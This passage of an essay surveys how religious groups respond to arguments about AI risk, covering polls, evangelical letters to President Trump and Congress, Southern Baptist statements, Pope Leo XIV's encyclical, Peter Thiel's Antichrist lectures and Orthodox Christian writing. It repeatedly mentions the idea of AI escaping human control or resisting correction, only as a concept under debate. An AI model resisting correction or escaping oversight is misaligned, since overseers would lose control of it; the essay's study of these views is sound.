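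The Black press has also covered AI in church as a question of authority. Boulware (2026), in *Survey*, described chatbots as a challenge to the role of pastors in the Black Church. It is still unknown whether Black Protestants find the extinction argument persuasive, and finding out would take a survey that includes several hundred of them.

### Religiosity and AI that can feel

One academic survey covered a topic closer to the long-term fears, AI with subjective experience. Such a system perceives the world from its own point of view and can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, while 31% agreed with banning it and 41% disagreed.

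More religious members of the public were more likely to support both immediate regulation and a ban. Dreksler and colleagues looked at religiosity alongside age, gender, political views and use of AI, so religious people being older or more conservative doesn't alone explain the result. It is consistent with the idea that believers think only God should create a mind. Among the AI researchers, however, those who were more religious were more supportive of governments encouraging such systems. The researchers came from several countries, and their religions may have had little in common with those of the American public.

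The finding comes from exploratory analyses rather than tests of a prediction, so the pattern may be due to chance. Each participant also saw only half of the policy statements, so about 360 members of the public answered each one. More importantly, supporting a ban on AI that feels is different from fearing AI that escapes control, because a system could be dangerous without feeling anything or could suffer and still be harmless. Most of the public (59%) did think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, but Dreksler and colleagues couldn't tell whether people wanted rules to protect humans, to protect the AI or for some other moral reason.

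### The May 2025 letter to President Trump

In an open letter to Donald Trump on 21 May 2025, two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went much further towards the loss-of-control argument than the pollsters had. Moore, who also founded a public relations firm, had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, hosts the letter as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

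They wrote to Trump as admirers, calling him "the AI President" and the world's leader "by Divine Providence". They described themselves as pro-science and wanted the AI revolution to go on "accelerating responsibly". They said of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win," but added that the US must not pursue victory regardless of the consequences. They wanted AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also mentioned mass unemployment and the danger of hostile people using AI. They proposed that Trump set up an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, and include people of faith and ethicists whose main motive isn't commercial.

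This request was modest, because a council could advise against a dangerous system but couldn't stop a company from building it. A year later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 Trump allies asked him for a stronger measure, the testing and approval of the most powerful models before release.

The letter's two main wishes may also conflict. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company are both close to building a smarter-than-human system, and neither knows how to control it. If the American company stops, it may lose the race that the ministers said America must win, but if it continues, it builds the machine they said nobody should build. Both wishes can be met only if a country can win with powerful tools that stay under human direction. Some AI researchers think this is possible, but the ministers didn't argue for it. The White House was already inclined to put the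 race first. Perrigo noted in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks saw regulation as a threat to America's position, and that many on his team dismissed the risk of AI escaping control.

Perrigo also reported that representatives of the Future of Life Institute had shared the letter with journalists, and he saw the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The institute's website still carries a form for new signatures. Its involvement doesn't establish who wrote the text. A group worried about human extinction would be unlikely to demand victory in an AI race on its own account, so the letter's demand for victory probably reflects either the ministers' own views or a judgement about what would keep Trump reading to the end. Still, the letter isn't evidence that churches reached the loss-of-control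 argument on their own.

The list of signatories is even weaker evidence of what church members think. Fox News reported 18 signatories at the start, some with large followings. Doug Clay, for example, is the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. The list has since grown to include a retired Church of England vicar and a man who described himself only as "Christian and father". Nobody polled Clay's congregations on whether they agreed with him.

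### The letters to Congress

Other religious leaders joined ordinary legislative debates about AI. In 2025 Congress twice considered preemption, which would block states from making their own AI rules. The National Association of Evangelicals joined a letter against the first attempt, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. When supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, the coalition Word & Wisdom (2025) organised another letter, dated 24 November. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counted 43 leaders behind it.

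The signatories were an unusually varied group. They included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Mat Staver of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, several rabbis, Latter-day Saints and a representative of a Buddhist AI project. They asked Congress to let states protect children from predatory online environments, people from AI-made sexual images and workers from opaque algorithmic decisions. They wrote, "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," and described AI as a tool, like fire or law.

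The 43 signers did not mention extinction or machines that resist correction. That may be why so many different people could sign. A rabbi and an evangelical lawyer can agree that a state may punish someone for making a fake nude picture of a teenager without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. Signing therefore doesn't show that someone believes in AI catastrophe. For campaigners concerned with loss of control, such a coalition is useful because it helps preserve state regulation, including any future state laws on advanced AI.

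In April 2026, faith leaders came a little closer to the question of control when they wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees. Axios (2026) quoted them as saying that a decision to use lethal force "must never be delegated to a machine". They found the Pentagon's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too vague, and the Secretary of Defense could change it at any time. But they were objecting to people choosing to hand over a decision, while the loss-of-control argument is about a machine keeping power that people are trying to take back.

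### Southern Baptists and the image of God

The Southern Baptists, whose convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have the longest record of official statements on AI. In 2019, their Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released an evangelical statement of principles that more than 70 leaders signed. Russell Moore, who then led the commission, said in a news release that no other issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI (quoted in Christianity Today, 2019). In June 2023, delegates to the convention's annual meeting adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which The Baptist Paper described as the first statement on AI ethics by a national denomination.

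These resolutions don't bind Southern Baptists, but in The Christian Post (2023) a former head of the commission called them a serious indicator of where the consensus lies. By that measure, AI has not become a priority, since none of the 11 texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about it. The closest was on why online worship can't replace a congregation that meets in person.

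The main argument in these statements rests on the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image and gives them dominion over other living things. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches that reprints the 2019 statement, says that human worth comes from God's decision to set people apart, not from their abilities or usefulness. A person with severe dementia therefore has the same worth as anyone else, and a machine would not gain that worth even if it outperformed people at everything. In this argument, God has also given people the task of caring for creation and will judge them on how they do it. They can use machines for the work but remain responsible for it.

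The 2019 signatories drew conclusions from this that people worried about losing control of AI would welcome. They denied that technology should ever "usurp or subvert" the dominion God gave to humanity. They denied that people may hand moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created", and said that even highly advanced AI should never receive governing authority. They also accepted that AI would far surpass many human abilities. The argument gives believers a reason to keep people in charge that doesn't depend on forecasts. It also answers technologists who think a more intelligent successor would deserve to inherit the Earth, because on this view human beings never owed their place to their intelligence.

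However, the signatories were saying what people ought not to do, while the loss-of-control argument is about what may happen to them anyway. They were reassuring about that possibility, writing that Christians "must not fear the future" because God rules over history and nothing people create can supplant humanity as his image bearers. An AI researcher could reply that bearing God's image wouldn't keep people from dying in a disaster caused by AI, just as it doesn't keep them from dying in floods. The signatories didn't deny that AI carries risks, but a pastor who reads the statement aloud is more likely to calm a congregation than to alarm it.

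Describing AI as a tool can have the same effect. The ERLC guide calls these systems "merely machines", mainly to discourage lonely teenagers from treating a chatbot as a friend. Theologically, this means that AI has no soul and no moral responsibility. A listener may wrongly conclude that AI can't act against its owner, but a system can pursue a goal that its designers failed to notice without having a soul or a conscience. Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, gave a different reason for rejecting the story of a creation that turns on its maker. He told Christianity Today that the Bible does not treat anything in creation as "either the villain or the savior".

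Believers may find it easy to combine trust in God's plan with support for careful regulation of AI. In the 2023 resolution, Southern Baptists confessed that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can usurp his power. They also called on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI "with the utmost care", and said that Christians must shape it before it affects their communities. Billet and colleagues found that belief in a divine cause goes with less support for extreme action, but the resolution is some evidence that this reluctance need not extend to careful regulation.

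The image-of-God argument also covers cases that don't involve loss of control. Suppose a state lets an accurate AI system decide which parents lose custody of their children, and officials can switch it off whenever they like. Someone who worries only about machines escaping control has little to object to, but the 2019 signatories would object strongly because the state has given a machine a power that God gave to people. They would object for the same reason to a superintelligence that governed well and always stopped when told to.

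## Pope Leo XIV and Peter Thiel: two opposed Christian readings of AI danger

Southern Baptist leaders asked governments to regulate AI with care but did not say how much power regulators should have. Two prominent Christians have since given opposite answers. Pope Leo XIV wants effective international institutions to oversee AI. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks such institutions could bring the Antichrist to power. In Christian teaching, the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ and wins a following before the end of history.

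### Leo's teaching on AI

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, often on a moral or social problem. Leo devoted his first, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. On 30 October he drew five points from it in an address to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, reproduced the points in English in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

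Leo argued that because people decide what becomes of AI, they have a duty to guide it, change it and sometimes refuse to use it. He warned that anyone who sees AI development only as a race may forget the people left behind. He preferred a reliable system to an "exceptionally powerful" one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The evangelical ministers who wrote to Donald Trump in 2025 had also rejected uncontrollable machines, but insisted that America must win the race.

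Leo called machines tools, not persons. In the encyclical he had written that AI systems don't feel joy or pain and don't know from within what love or responsibility means. He thinks giving them rights or legal personhood, as some people propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". Suppose a hospital's AI orders a fatal dose of a drug. If the law held the AI responsible, the company that sold it and the hospital that relied on it could both avoid blame, leaving the patient's family to sue the software.

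Leo argued that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective and informed human oversight. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests would presumably not meet that standard. He gave the example of a person reduced to a data point when an official enters the name on a list. This is a target list in the Vatican's English text but a list of suspects in the Italian, which sounds more like police work than war. Leo also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

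Leo asked that the benefits of AI reach those most in need. He said that perhaps the most urgent challenge was that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions to put them into practice, "particularly effective international institutions". He wanted shared standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm. In August, according to the National Catholic Reporter, he had told Catholic legislators that oversight helps ensure that "no single ideology or interest" dictates the values built into AI. He was therefore also worried about concentrated power, including the dependence of poor countries on rich ones.

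### Which AI risk arguments Leo accepts

Leo accepts the argument about misuse. According to a message the Holy See Press Office (2026) published in July, two worries behind the encyclical were the misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". The St. Louis Review reported that at the encyclical's launch in May, Leo said "very troubling voices" had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. These conversations had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed".

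Most of Leo's examples of lost agency concern people choosing to hand over decisions, like those in the faith leaders' letter on lethal force. His remarks about ungovernable weapons and powerful systems that nobody can control come closer to the loss-of-control argument. But none of his five points in October mentioned superintelligence, human extinction or an AI that resists correction.

This was despite his contact with people who worry about those things. In his speech at the encyclical's launch, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanked Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and accepted an invitation to "walk together". In October, Marcus reports, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell spoke at a small private meeting just before the group met Leo. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the ministers' letter to Trump, and Russell is a computer scientist who has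 long warned about loss of control. Leo may doubt the extinction argument, or he may think his case is stronger without it.

Leo's choice to include an AI executive in the launch could make him less persuasive to highly distrustful audiences. The executive's presence gives churchgoers who trust Leo a reason to think that the industry takes the danger seriously, but people who suspect technology companies of writing their own rules might conclude that the companies had influenced the pope too.

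### Catholic reception and Leo's popularity

The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the US bishops' conference, welcomed the encyclical and that the conference encouraged everyone to read it. Bishops would be expected to welcome an encyclical, so their response is little evidence of what parishioners thought. Conservatives' reaction to the encyclical is hard to separate from Leo's wider quarrel with the Trump administration. In April, before the encyclical appeared, Leo clashed publicly with Trump and Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, over the war in Iran.

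Conservative Catholics who are uneasy with Leo can also appeal to an earlier pope. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Benedict XVI best suits American Catholics who have aligned themselves with the Trump administration. Thiel relies on Benedict too. *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?* (Ventureyra, 2026), published in the conservative Catholic magazine Crisis, described Thiel as the most unlikely of end-time prophets.

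The research institute PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* (June 2026) has the best polling on Leo's standing in the United States. PRRI's *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026) adds figures for Trump in each religious group.

| Group | Favourable to Leo | Favourable to Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 56% | 34% |
| Republicans | 47% | 79% |
| Republican Catholics | 67% | 76% |
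| White evangelical Protestants | 41% | 67% |
| White Catholics | 75% | 46% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 64% | 23% |
| Black Protestants | 52% | 13% |
| No religious affiliation | 54% | 21% |

Leo is popular with the country as a whole, but Trump is more popular than him among Republicans and white evangelicals, the groups that campaigners hope a religious messenger could reach. Even Republican Catholics rate Trump slightly above Leo. Among white Catholics, 75% view Leo favourably, well below the 90% who viewed Pope Francis favourably in 2015.

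At least 43% of Republican Catholics must view both Leo and Trump favourably, since the two men's ratings in that group, 67% and 76%, add up to 143%. The same calculation gives at least 26% of all Republicans. These people receive conflicting cues on AI, because Leo wants international oversight and Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of China. The poll doesn't show which of the two they would follow, or whether they know that the two disagree.

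Favourability ratings don't measure whether people are persuaded by Leo's arguments about AI. Someone may admire him for his kindness to migrants without knowing that he has views on AI. PRRI's poll also couldn't have measured the response to the encyclical, because Leo hadn't yet signed it. PRRI interviewed more than 5,000 adults from 1 to 8 May, according to Baptist News Global. In an April ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered by Good Morning America, 41% of Americans viewed Leo favourably, 16% viewed him unfavourably and 43% had no opinion.

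In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans sided with Leo than with Trump in their dispute over Iran. Many of them could have reached that view without Leo's influence, since two-thirds of Americans in PRRI's poll viewed Trump's handling of the war unfavourably. Finding out whether he changes minds about AI requires an experiment, such as the survey that tested one of his statements on voters.

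### Thiel's argument

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, which became national news when The Washington Post reported on leaked audio. He and Sam Wolfe then wrote "Voyages to the End of the World" for the November issue of First Things, a conservative religious journal. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. In July the journal published his and Wolfe's second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", and he lectured again in Nashville that autumn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traced the argument through the lectures and essays.

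In a Hoover Institution interview, Thiel described the Antichrist as a type of person who seeks to dominate the world, and suggested Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. A listener therefore doesn't have to picture a literal demon to follow his argument. Thiel thinks a modern Antichrist would succeed as a capable administrator who promises to prevent the destruction of humanity, rather than as a mad scientist who threatens it.

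The argument begins with people's fear that nuclear weapons, climate change or AI could destroy them, which makes them want someone to keep them safe. No country can protect itself alone, because a dangerous AI built abroad could still harm it. The rules therefore have to cover the whole world, and somebody has to enforce them. Whoever enforced them would have more power than any ruler in history, and people would have given him that power gratefully.

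Thiel and Wolfe connect this with St Paul's warning in 1 Thessalonians that destruction will come suddenly when people are saying "peace and safety". They also draw on *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900) by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a humanitarian and a pacifist whom the world comes to love before it obeys him. He wins over most Christians with offers rather than persecution: a restored papacy for Catholics, a great centre of learning for the Orthodox and a biblical institute for Protestants.

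Thiel believes that a world government of this kind would also stop progress. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), says he sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, a worldwide limit on AI would both empower a tyrant and block the most likely way out of stagnation.

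Thiel calls campaigners for AI safety "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He applies the term to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In his account, they help to build treaties, regulators and moratoriums for good reasons, without knowingly serving evil, and a later ruler takes control of what they built. According to Lichtenberg, recent reports suggest that Thiel now sees Leo's openness to AI regulation in the same way.

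### The danger of a government nobody can leave

Part of this argument deserves serious attention even from readers who reject the theology. There have usually been countries beyond a tyranny's control. In 1989, thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, and their departure helped bring down the East German government. A world government would leave people no other country to escape to, and it would have no foreign rivals to expose its failures, shelter its critics or show its citizens that people elsewhere live better.

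AI could make such a government more durable. Dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to shoot, and informers, who can't listen to everyone. An AI system could read every message and fire on anyone it was ordered to. If such a government took power to prevent extinction, it might succeed in preventing it and still rule for centuries, which many people would also consider a catastrophe.

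Fear also makes emergency powers easier to grant and harder to take back. The official who runs the AI regulator can always say that the danger hasn't passed, and citizens who can't inspect the technology have no way to check. This can happen even if the official is honest, just as Solovyov's Antichrist sincerely believes that he is completing the work Christ began.

### Christian replies to Thiel

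Thiel's Rome lectures met a hostile reception. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". Catholic universities initially associated with the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Avvenire, the newspaper of the Italian bishops' conference, called Thiel an "agent of chaos" (Hale, 2026, *JD Vance's Top Donor Brings His War on the Pope to Rome*), a label that doesn't answer his argument.

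*The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised both Francis and Leo, had already repudiated Thiel's plan. His essay is titled "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?", according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. In the Church's usage, a heretic is a Christian who distorts the faith, so the charge places Thiel within the Christian tradition and accuses him of misusing it.

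The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro made the most direct objection, quoted in Yuin Labs' *Termites*, that Thiel turns any attempt to regulate or slow AI into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Spadaro (2026) began his criticism with Thiel's move from finance to scripture. He agreed with the French journal Le Grand Continent that the visit was a theological and political operation. Melloni, another contributor to the journal, had compared it to an attempt at "theological regime change". On this reading, Thiel went to Rome partly to challenge who gets to interpret Christian teaching about technology.

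Other critics say Thiel misuses his sources. The Appia Institute essay argues that he misunderstands Benedict. Thiel studied under René Girard, who held that societies keep order by uniting against scapegoats and that the Bible exposes this violence. Thiel often speaks of the *katechon*, the biblical term for whatever holds back the end times. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* objects that nobody can use Girard to sanctify a political power that holds back evil by force. The dispute has practical stakes, because a state with enough power to stop the Antichrist might itself become the Antichrist.

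Evangelical and other Protestant writers are divided over Thiel. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, an opinion piece in an American evangelical magazine, is fairly receptive and argues that his thinking suits an age full of apocalyptic fears. Patheos' *Peter Thiel and Antichrist* (2026), an interview with the pastor C.R. Wiley, treats Thiel sympathetically as an independent-minded conservative. By contrast, Leonardo De Chirico wrote in Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026) that Thiel was mixing ideas about the end times with a politics of rule by the rich. The Christian website Seen & Unseen turned to the letters of John, where the spirit of the Antichrist is the refusal to acknowledge Jesus. By that definition, supporting safety tests for AI does not in itself make someone a servant of the Antichrist.

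Lichtenberg also points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. Palantir sells surveillance technology, and Thiel opposed regulation on economic grounds long before he did so on religious ones. His interests are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere.

### Does regulation lead to world government?

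Most AI rules don't create anything close to a world government. A law that requires companies to test a model before selling it in California needs inspectors and courts only in California. The European Union's AI Act, one of the rules that Lichtenberg thinks Thiel's argument condemns, binds companies that do business in Europe but gives the EU no authority over the Chinese army.

International agreements also usually leave national governments in charge. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country chooses its own target, and the United States has withdrawn twice. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without gaining an army or taking control of any government. These cases are evidence against the idea that safety agreements reliably lead to world government.

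Thiel could reasonably reply that some of these agreements failed to stop the countries that most wanted to break them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb three years later. One more nuclear state didn't end the world, but people who think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do so will find it hard to accept a treaty that countries can leave. They may keep asking for stronger enforcement until no country can refuse.

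How strict enforcement would have to be depends largely on the technology. If only a huge data center can produce a dangerous system, inspectors could watch a limited number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. If people could one day build such a system on a few ordinary computers, an effective ban might require monitoring almost everyone. Thiel's warning is much more plausible in that case than when he applies it to AI regulation in general.

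Thiel also leaves out the possibility that a company or government that controlled a superintelligence before anyone else might be able to overpower its rivals and dominate the world without a treaty or a frightened public. Fear of an unchecked ruler is therefore also a reason to restrain AI developers. Leo's proposals would restrain them, and his demand that people be able to challenge decisions could also restrain the regulator. But he hasn't explained what would make an international institution "effective", or whether a country could refuse to obey it. Thiel's question about who controls the controllers deserves a more detailed answer than Leo gave in October.

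### Could any safety proposal count against Thiel's theory?

It is hard to think of a safety proposal that would convince a committed follower of Thiel's theory about the Antichrist that it is wrong. Thiel has said that the Antichrist will probably appear as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, so a kind regulator would fit the theory, and a harsh one would also fit because tyrants are harsh. Under the theory, even a campaigner who insists that she opposes world government may be serving the Antichrist without knowing it.

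A sign is evidence of the Antichrist only if it is more likely when he is coming than when he isn't. Scientists who fear a new technology will ask for rules in either case. If the chance of hearing such calls were 90% in both cases, hearing them shouldn't change a person's estimate that he is coming. Thiel would need to name something we wouldn't expect from ordinary concern about safety alone.

In his July essay, extracted in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel wrote that nobody else was talking about the Antichrist, and that Christians in most periods would have taken this silence as a clear sign of the Antichrist's arrival. He expected the Church to ignore his lectures, but found a crowd of photographers outside. By that test, the reaction in Rome was mild evidence that the Antichrist is not coming soon. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says Thiel's claim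 about the silence is untrue.

The theory can also easily be applied to Thiel himself. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, responded to the Nashville lectures by pointing to Thiel's own extreme wealth, his political influence and the technology he supplies for watching citizens. If the same signs fit both a regulator and the regulator's chief opponent, they are little help in identifying the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) includes a report by someone who attended two of the lectures and thought Thiel was avoiding committing to one answer about who the Antichrist might be.

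In Solovyov's story, an Orthodox elder tests the Antichrist by asking what he believes about Christ, and the Antichrist can't answer. Leo could answer easily, but that wouldn't clear him of being an unwitting helper, since most of the Christians in the story have already accepted the Antichrist's offer.

Thiel's argument would be more useful if he said which AI rules he would accept. He could ask of each proposal whether a country can leave the agreement, whether any new powers expire, whether a court can overrule the regulator, and whether enforcement requires spying on ordinary people. Both Christians and atheists could use these tests. Some safety proposals would pass and others would fail, so the tests would not justify treating every campaigner for AI safety as a helper of the Antichrist.

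### What ordinary believers think

Nearly everyone in this dispute is a priest, scholar, journalist or investor. Thiel gave the Rome lectures to invited guests. His first essay was First Things' second most popular article of 2025, according to Farrow, which shows that religious intellectuals were curious about it. Far more people have read news stories about the lectures, but many of those stories were mocking or hostile, and people can enjoy reading about a billionaire's views on the Antichrist without sharing them.

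There is no good evidence that ordinary believers have taken up Thiel's reading. PRRI, Barna and Lifeway didn't ask whether regulating AI could help the Antichrist. The evangelical leaders who have acted on AI have mostly supported regulation. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed a letter defending the right of states to regulate AI two months after Thiel's San Francisco lectures, and the Southern Baptists had called for regulation even earlier.

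The idea could still spread, since many Americans already think that the end times have begun. PRRI found that 70% of adults would prefer the United States to cooperate with other nations and use force only as a last resort, but white evangelicals were one of the few groups without a solid majority for this. The question was about military force, so it is only a rough guide to how people would see an international AI regulator. Research on divine-cause beliefs suggests that some believers will resist drastic measures whatever Thiel says.

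Politicians could spread Thiel's argument much more widely than lectures can. Thiel financed Vance's Senate campaign, and in his memoir *Communion* (2026) Vance credits Thiel as a major figure in his path to the Catholic Church. This doesn't mean Vance thinks AI regulators serve the Antichrist. If he or a well-known pastor began to say so, pollsters would need to find out how many people already feared a world government on biblical grounds. Otherwise they might attribute to Thiel a suspicion that many churchgoers had held since childhood.

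## Orthodox Christian, Haredi Jewish and Muslim responses

Eastern Orthodox Christians, Haredi Jews and Muslims each lack a leader who can set out one teaching on AI for the whole community, as the pope can for Catholics. Believers may therefore hear different answers from different religious authorities, and still others from websites with no authority. Much of the evidence on these groups comes from Greece, Romania and Israel rather than the United States. The evidence covers what leaders and writers have told believers about AI much better than what believers think.

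### What Orthodox Christians find online

*Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* (Nicolaidis and Costache, 2026) is a study of what an Orthodox Christian without theological training would learn about AI from the internet. It covers church documents, reports on conferences and seminars, and independent articles, interviews and videos in English, Greek and Romanian. Nicolaidis and Costache wanted to know what ordinary believers see, so they left out books and research papers. They also left out everything published after 2023.

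The most alarmed commentators were independent. Cristina Roman wrote on a Romanian site in 2017 that antichrists were preparing the way for AI to replace human consciousness. In 2023 the Greek writer Eleftherios Kosmidis attacked a conference on using AI to help people with autism, which the Archdiocese of Athens had helped to organise. He thought the archbishop was about to surrender to the "New Age". A Romanian news site published an anonymous story about an unnamed priest who tried to get ChatGPT to declare Orthodoxy the only true church. The story ended by suggesting, with no connection to the conversation, that AI was the Beast of the Apocalypse and might soon rule humankind.

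Other writers were calmer, for reasons that Nicolaidis and Costache also reject. Răzvan Ionescu argued that machines will never be intelligent because they have no consciousness, and a monk known as Father Teologos said that no algorithm can copy human intelligence because it is a gift of the Holy Spirit. People who accept this have no reason to worry about superintelligence, even if they strictly limit their children's screen time. But neither this theological point nor the Southern Baptist guide's description of AI as "merely machines" answers the argument about loss of control.

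The best-informed contributors accepted that AI was making real progress. Marius Dorobantu, who studies theology and AI, said people should make the final decision in matters that strongly affect human lives. The theologian Stavros Yangazoglou wanted Orthodox thinkers to prepare for misuse but opposed placing barriers or prohibitions on science.

### From identity cards to AI

In 2021 Dan Tănăsescu claimed on a Moldovan Orthodox website that 5G phone networks, brain implants and cryptocurrency would allow AI to take over the world and replace human beings. These largely unrelated technologies fit an older fear of the mark of the beast, which is placed on the right hand or forehead and without which nobody can buy or sell. In 1987 Paisios, a Greek monk on Mount Athos, warned in a widely copied text that barcodes and computerised identity cards were preparing people to accept this mark. Some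 Romanian monks objected to passports with electronic chips on similar grounds in 2009.

Tănăsescu's version still centres on the body and money. An implant would put the mark under the skin, and a digital currency could give someone control over buying and selling. But in Paisios's warning the technology serves a human tyrant, and a believer can refuse the card. It is much less clear what a believer could refuse in Tănăsescu's article, where the machine itself takes over.

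This brings the story closer to the loss-of-control argument, which still differs in that it doesn't require anyone to want the takeover. Tănăsescu thought people were to be sacrificed for a "neoliberal" agenda, which implies that somebody does. A believer who already suspects a plot might take a scientist's warning about an accident as an admission that the plot exists.

Paisios, whom the Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople declared a saint in 2015, worried about identity cards. A priest who tells his parishioners not to worry about AI and implants may have to explain why a saint had similar fears.

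### Official Orthodox positions

In 2016, bishops from ten of the fourteen self-governing Orthodox churches met in Crete. They called scientific research a gift from God but warned that some of its uses were dangerous. Nicolaidis and Costache treat this as the mainstream view, although the Russian church, the largest of the fourteen, did not attend. They concede that most official statements on technology are pastoral advice that lacks general approval, which has left room for more frightening accounts.

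Some official statements were frightening too. In 2019 Georgios Lekkas, who worked for the Church of Greece's office at the European Union, commented on draft European guidelines for AI. He expected AI to become autonomous "in a very short time" and called for research that merges humans with machines to be treated as a crime against humanity. He later warned that ordinary people could share the fate of the native peoples of Australia and America if "sophisticated human-machines" came to dominate them. Of the official Orthodox statements in the article, this comes closest to the argument that humans could lose control of AI. But the danger he describes comes from enhanced humans, and a ban on brain implants would not prevent the danger from a superintelligence in a data center.

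Views differed within Lekkas's own church. At a meeting of its bishops that October, Metropolitan Nikolaos of Mesogaia said the Church did not object to the development of AI systems, only to the belief that technology could make people all-knowing and all-powerful. In Russia, by contrast, a representative of the Moscow Patriarchate argued in 2021 that the Church must make sure AI research doesn't lead to humanity's downfall.

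Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew, first in honour among Orthodox bishops but unable to give orders to the other churches, has used stronger language since then. Newsday reports that in May 2025 he told an audience at Athens University that faith should be humanity's safeguard as it faces an "impending robotocracy". Two months later he spoke of "a crisis of modernity" at an interfaith meeting in Istanbul on debt and the ethical development of AI, according to Africanews (2025).

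A campaigner who quoted only Bartholomew's word "robotocracy", which sounds like rule by machines, would misrepresent him, because his other remarks are mild. In *Technology and AI*, an undated collection from the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate, a lay order that supports him, he calls AI "significant, promising, and multidimensional". He also says there that it must not push human beings to the margins, and that he is confident institutions will cooperate on an ethical and legal framework.

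### How many Orthodox believers are alarmed?

Nicolaidis and Costache surveyed websites for *Contemporary Orthodox Christian Views of Artificial Intelligence in “Cradle” and “Diaspora” Communities*, published in Science and Belief in Society. They write that fear of AI seemed widespread when they planned the research. The article helps show where such fear could come from, but not how common it is, because they chose examples to show a range of opinion and didn't measure how many people read each page or believed it. They also advocate closer engagement between Orthodoxy and science, and the views they call balanced tend to be the ones they share.

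In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Church Activities*, Nikolov and Nikolova surveyed 80 members of the Bulgarian Orthodox Church, 15 of them clergy. Average trust in AI was 3.2 on a five-point scale. In response to an open question about the main risks, 38 people mentioned pastoral care becoming impersonal, 29 a decline in spirituality and prayer, and 21 manipulation or false theology, while the researchers counted no answers under apocalypse.

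That is limited evidence of calm, because the question was about risks in church activities. The researchers recruited lay participants through Orthodox online groups and personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent Bulgarian believers. The results also contain an error, giving 54.2% as both the share who think AI could influence religious beliefs and the share who deny it. The study suggests only that some Orthodox churchgoers, like many American Protestants, think first about the priest's role when asked about AI.

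### Haredi restrictions

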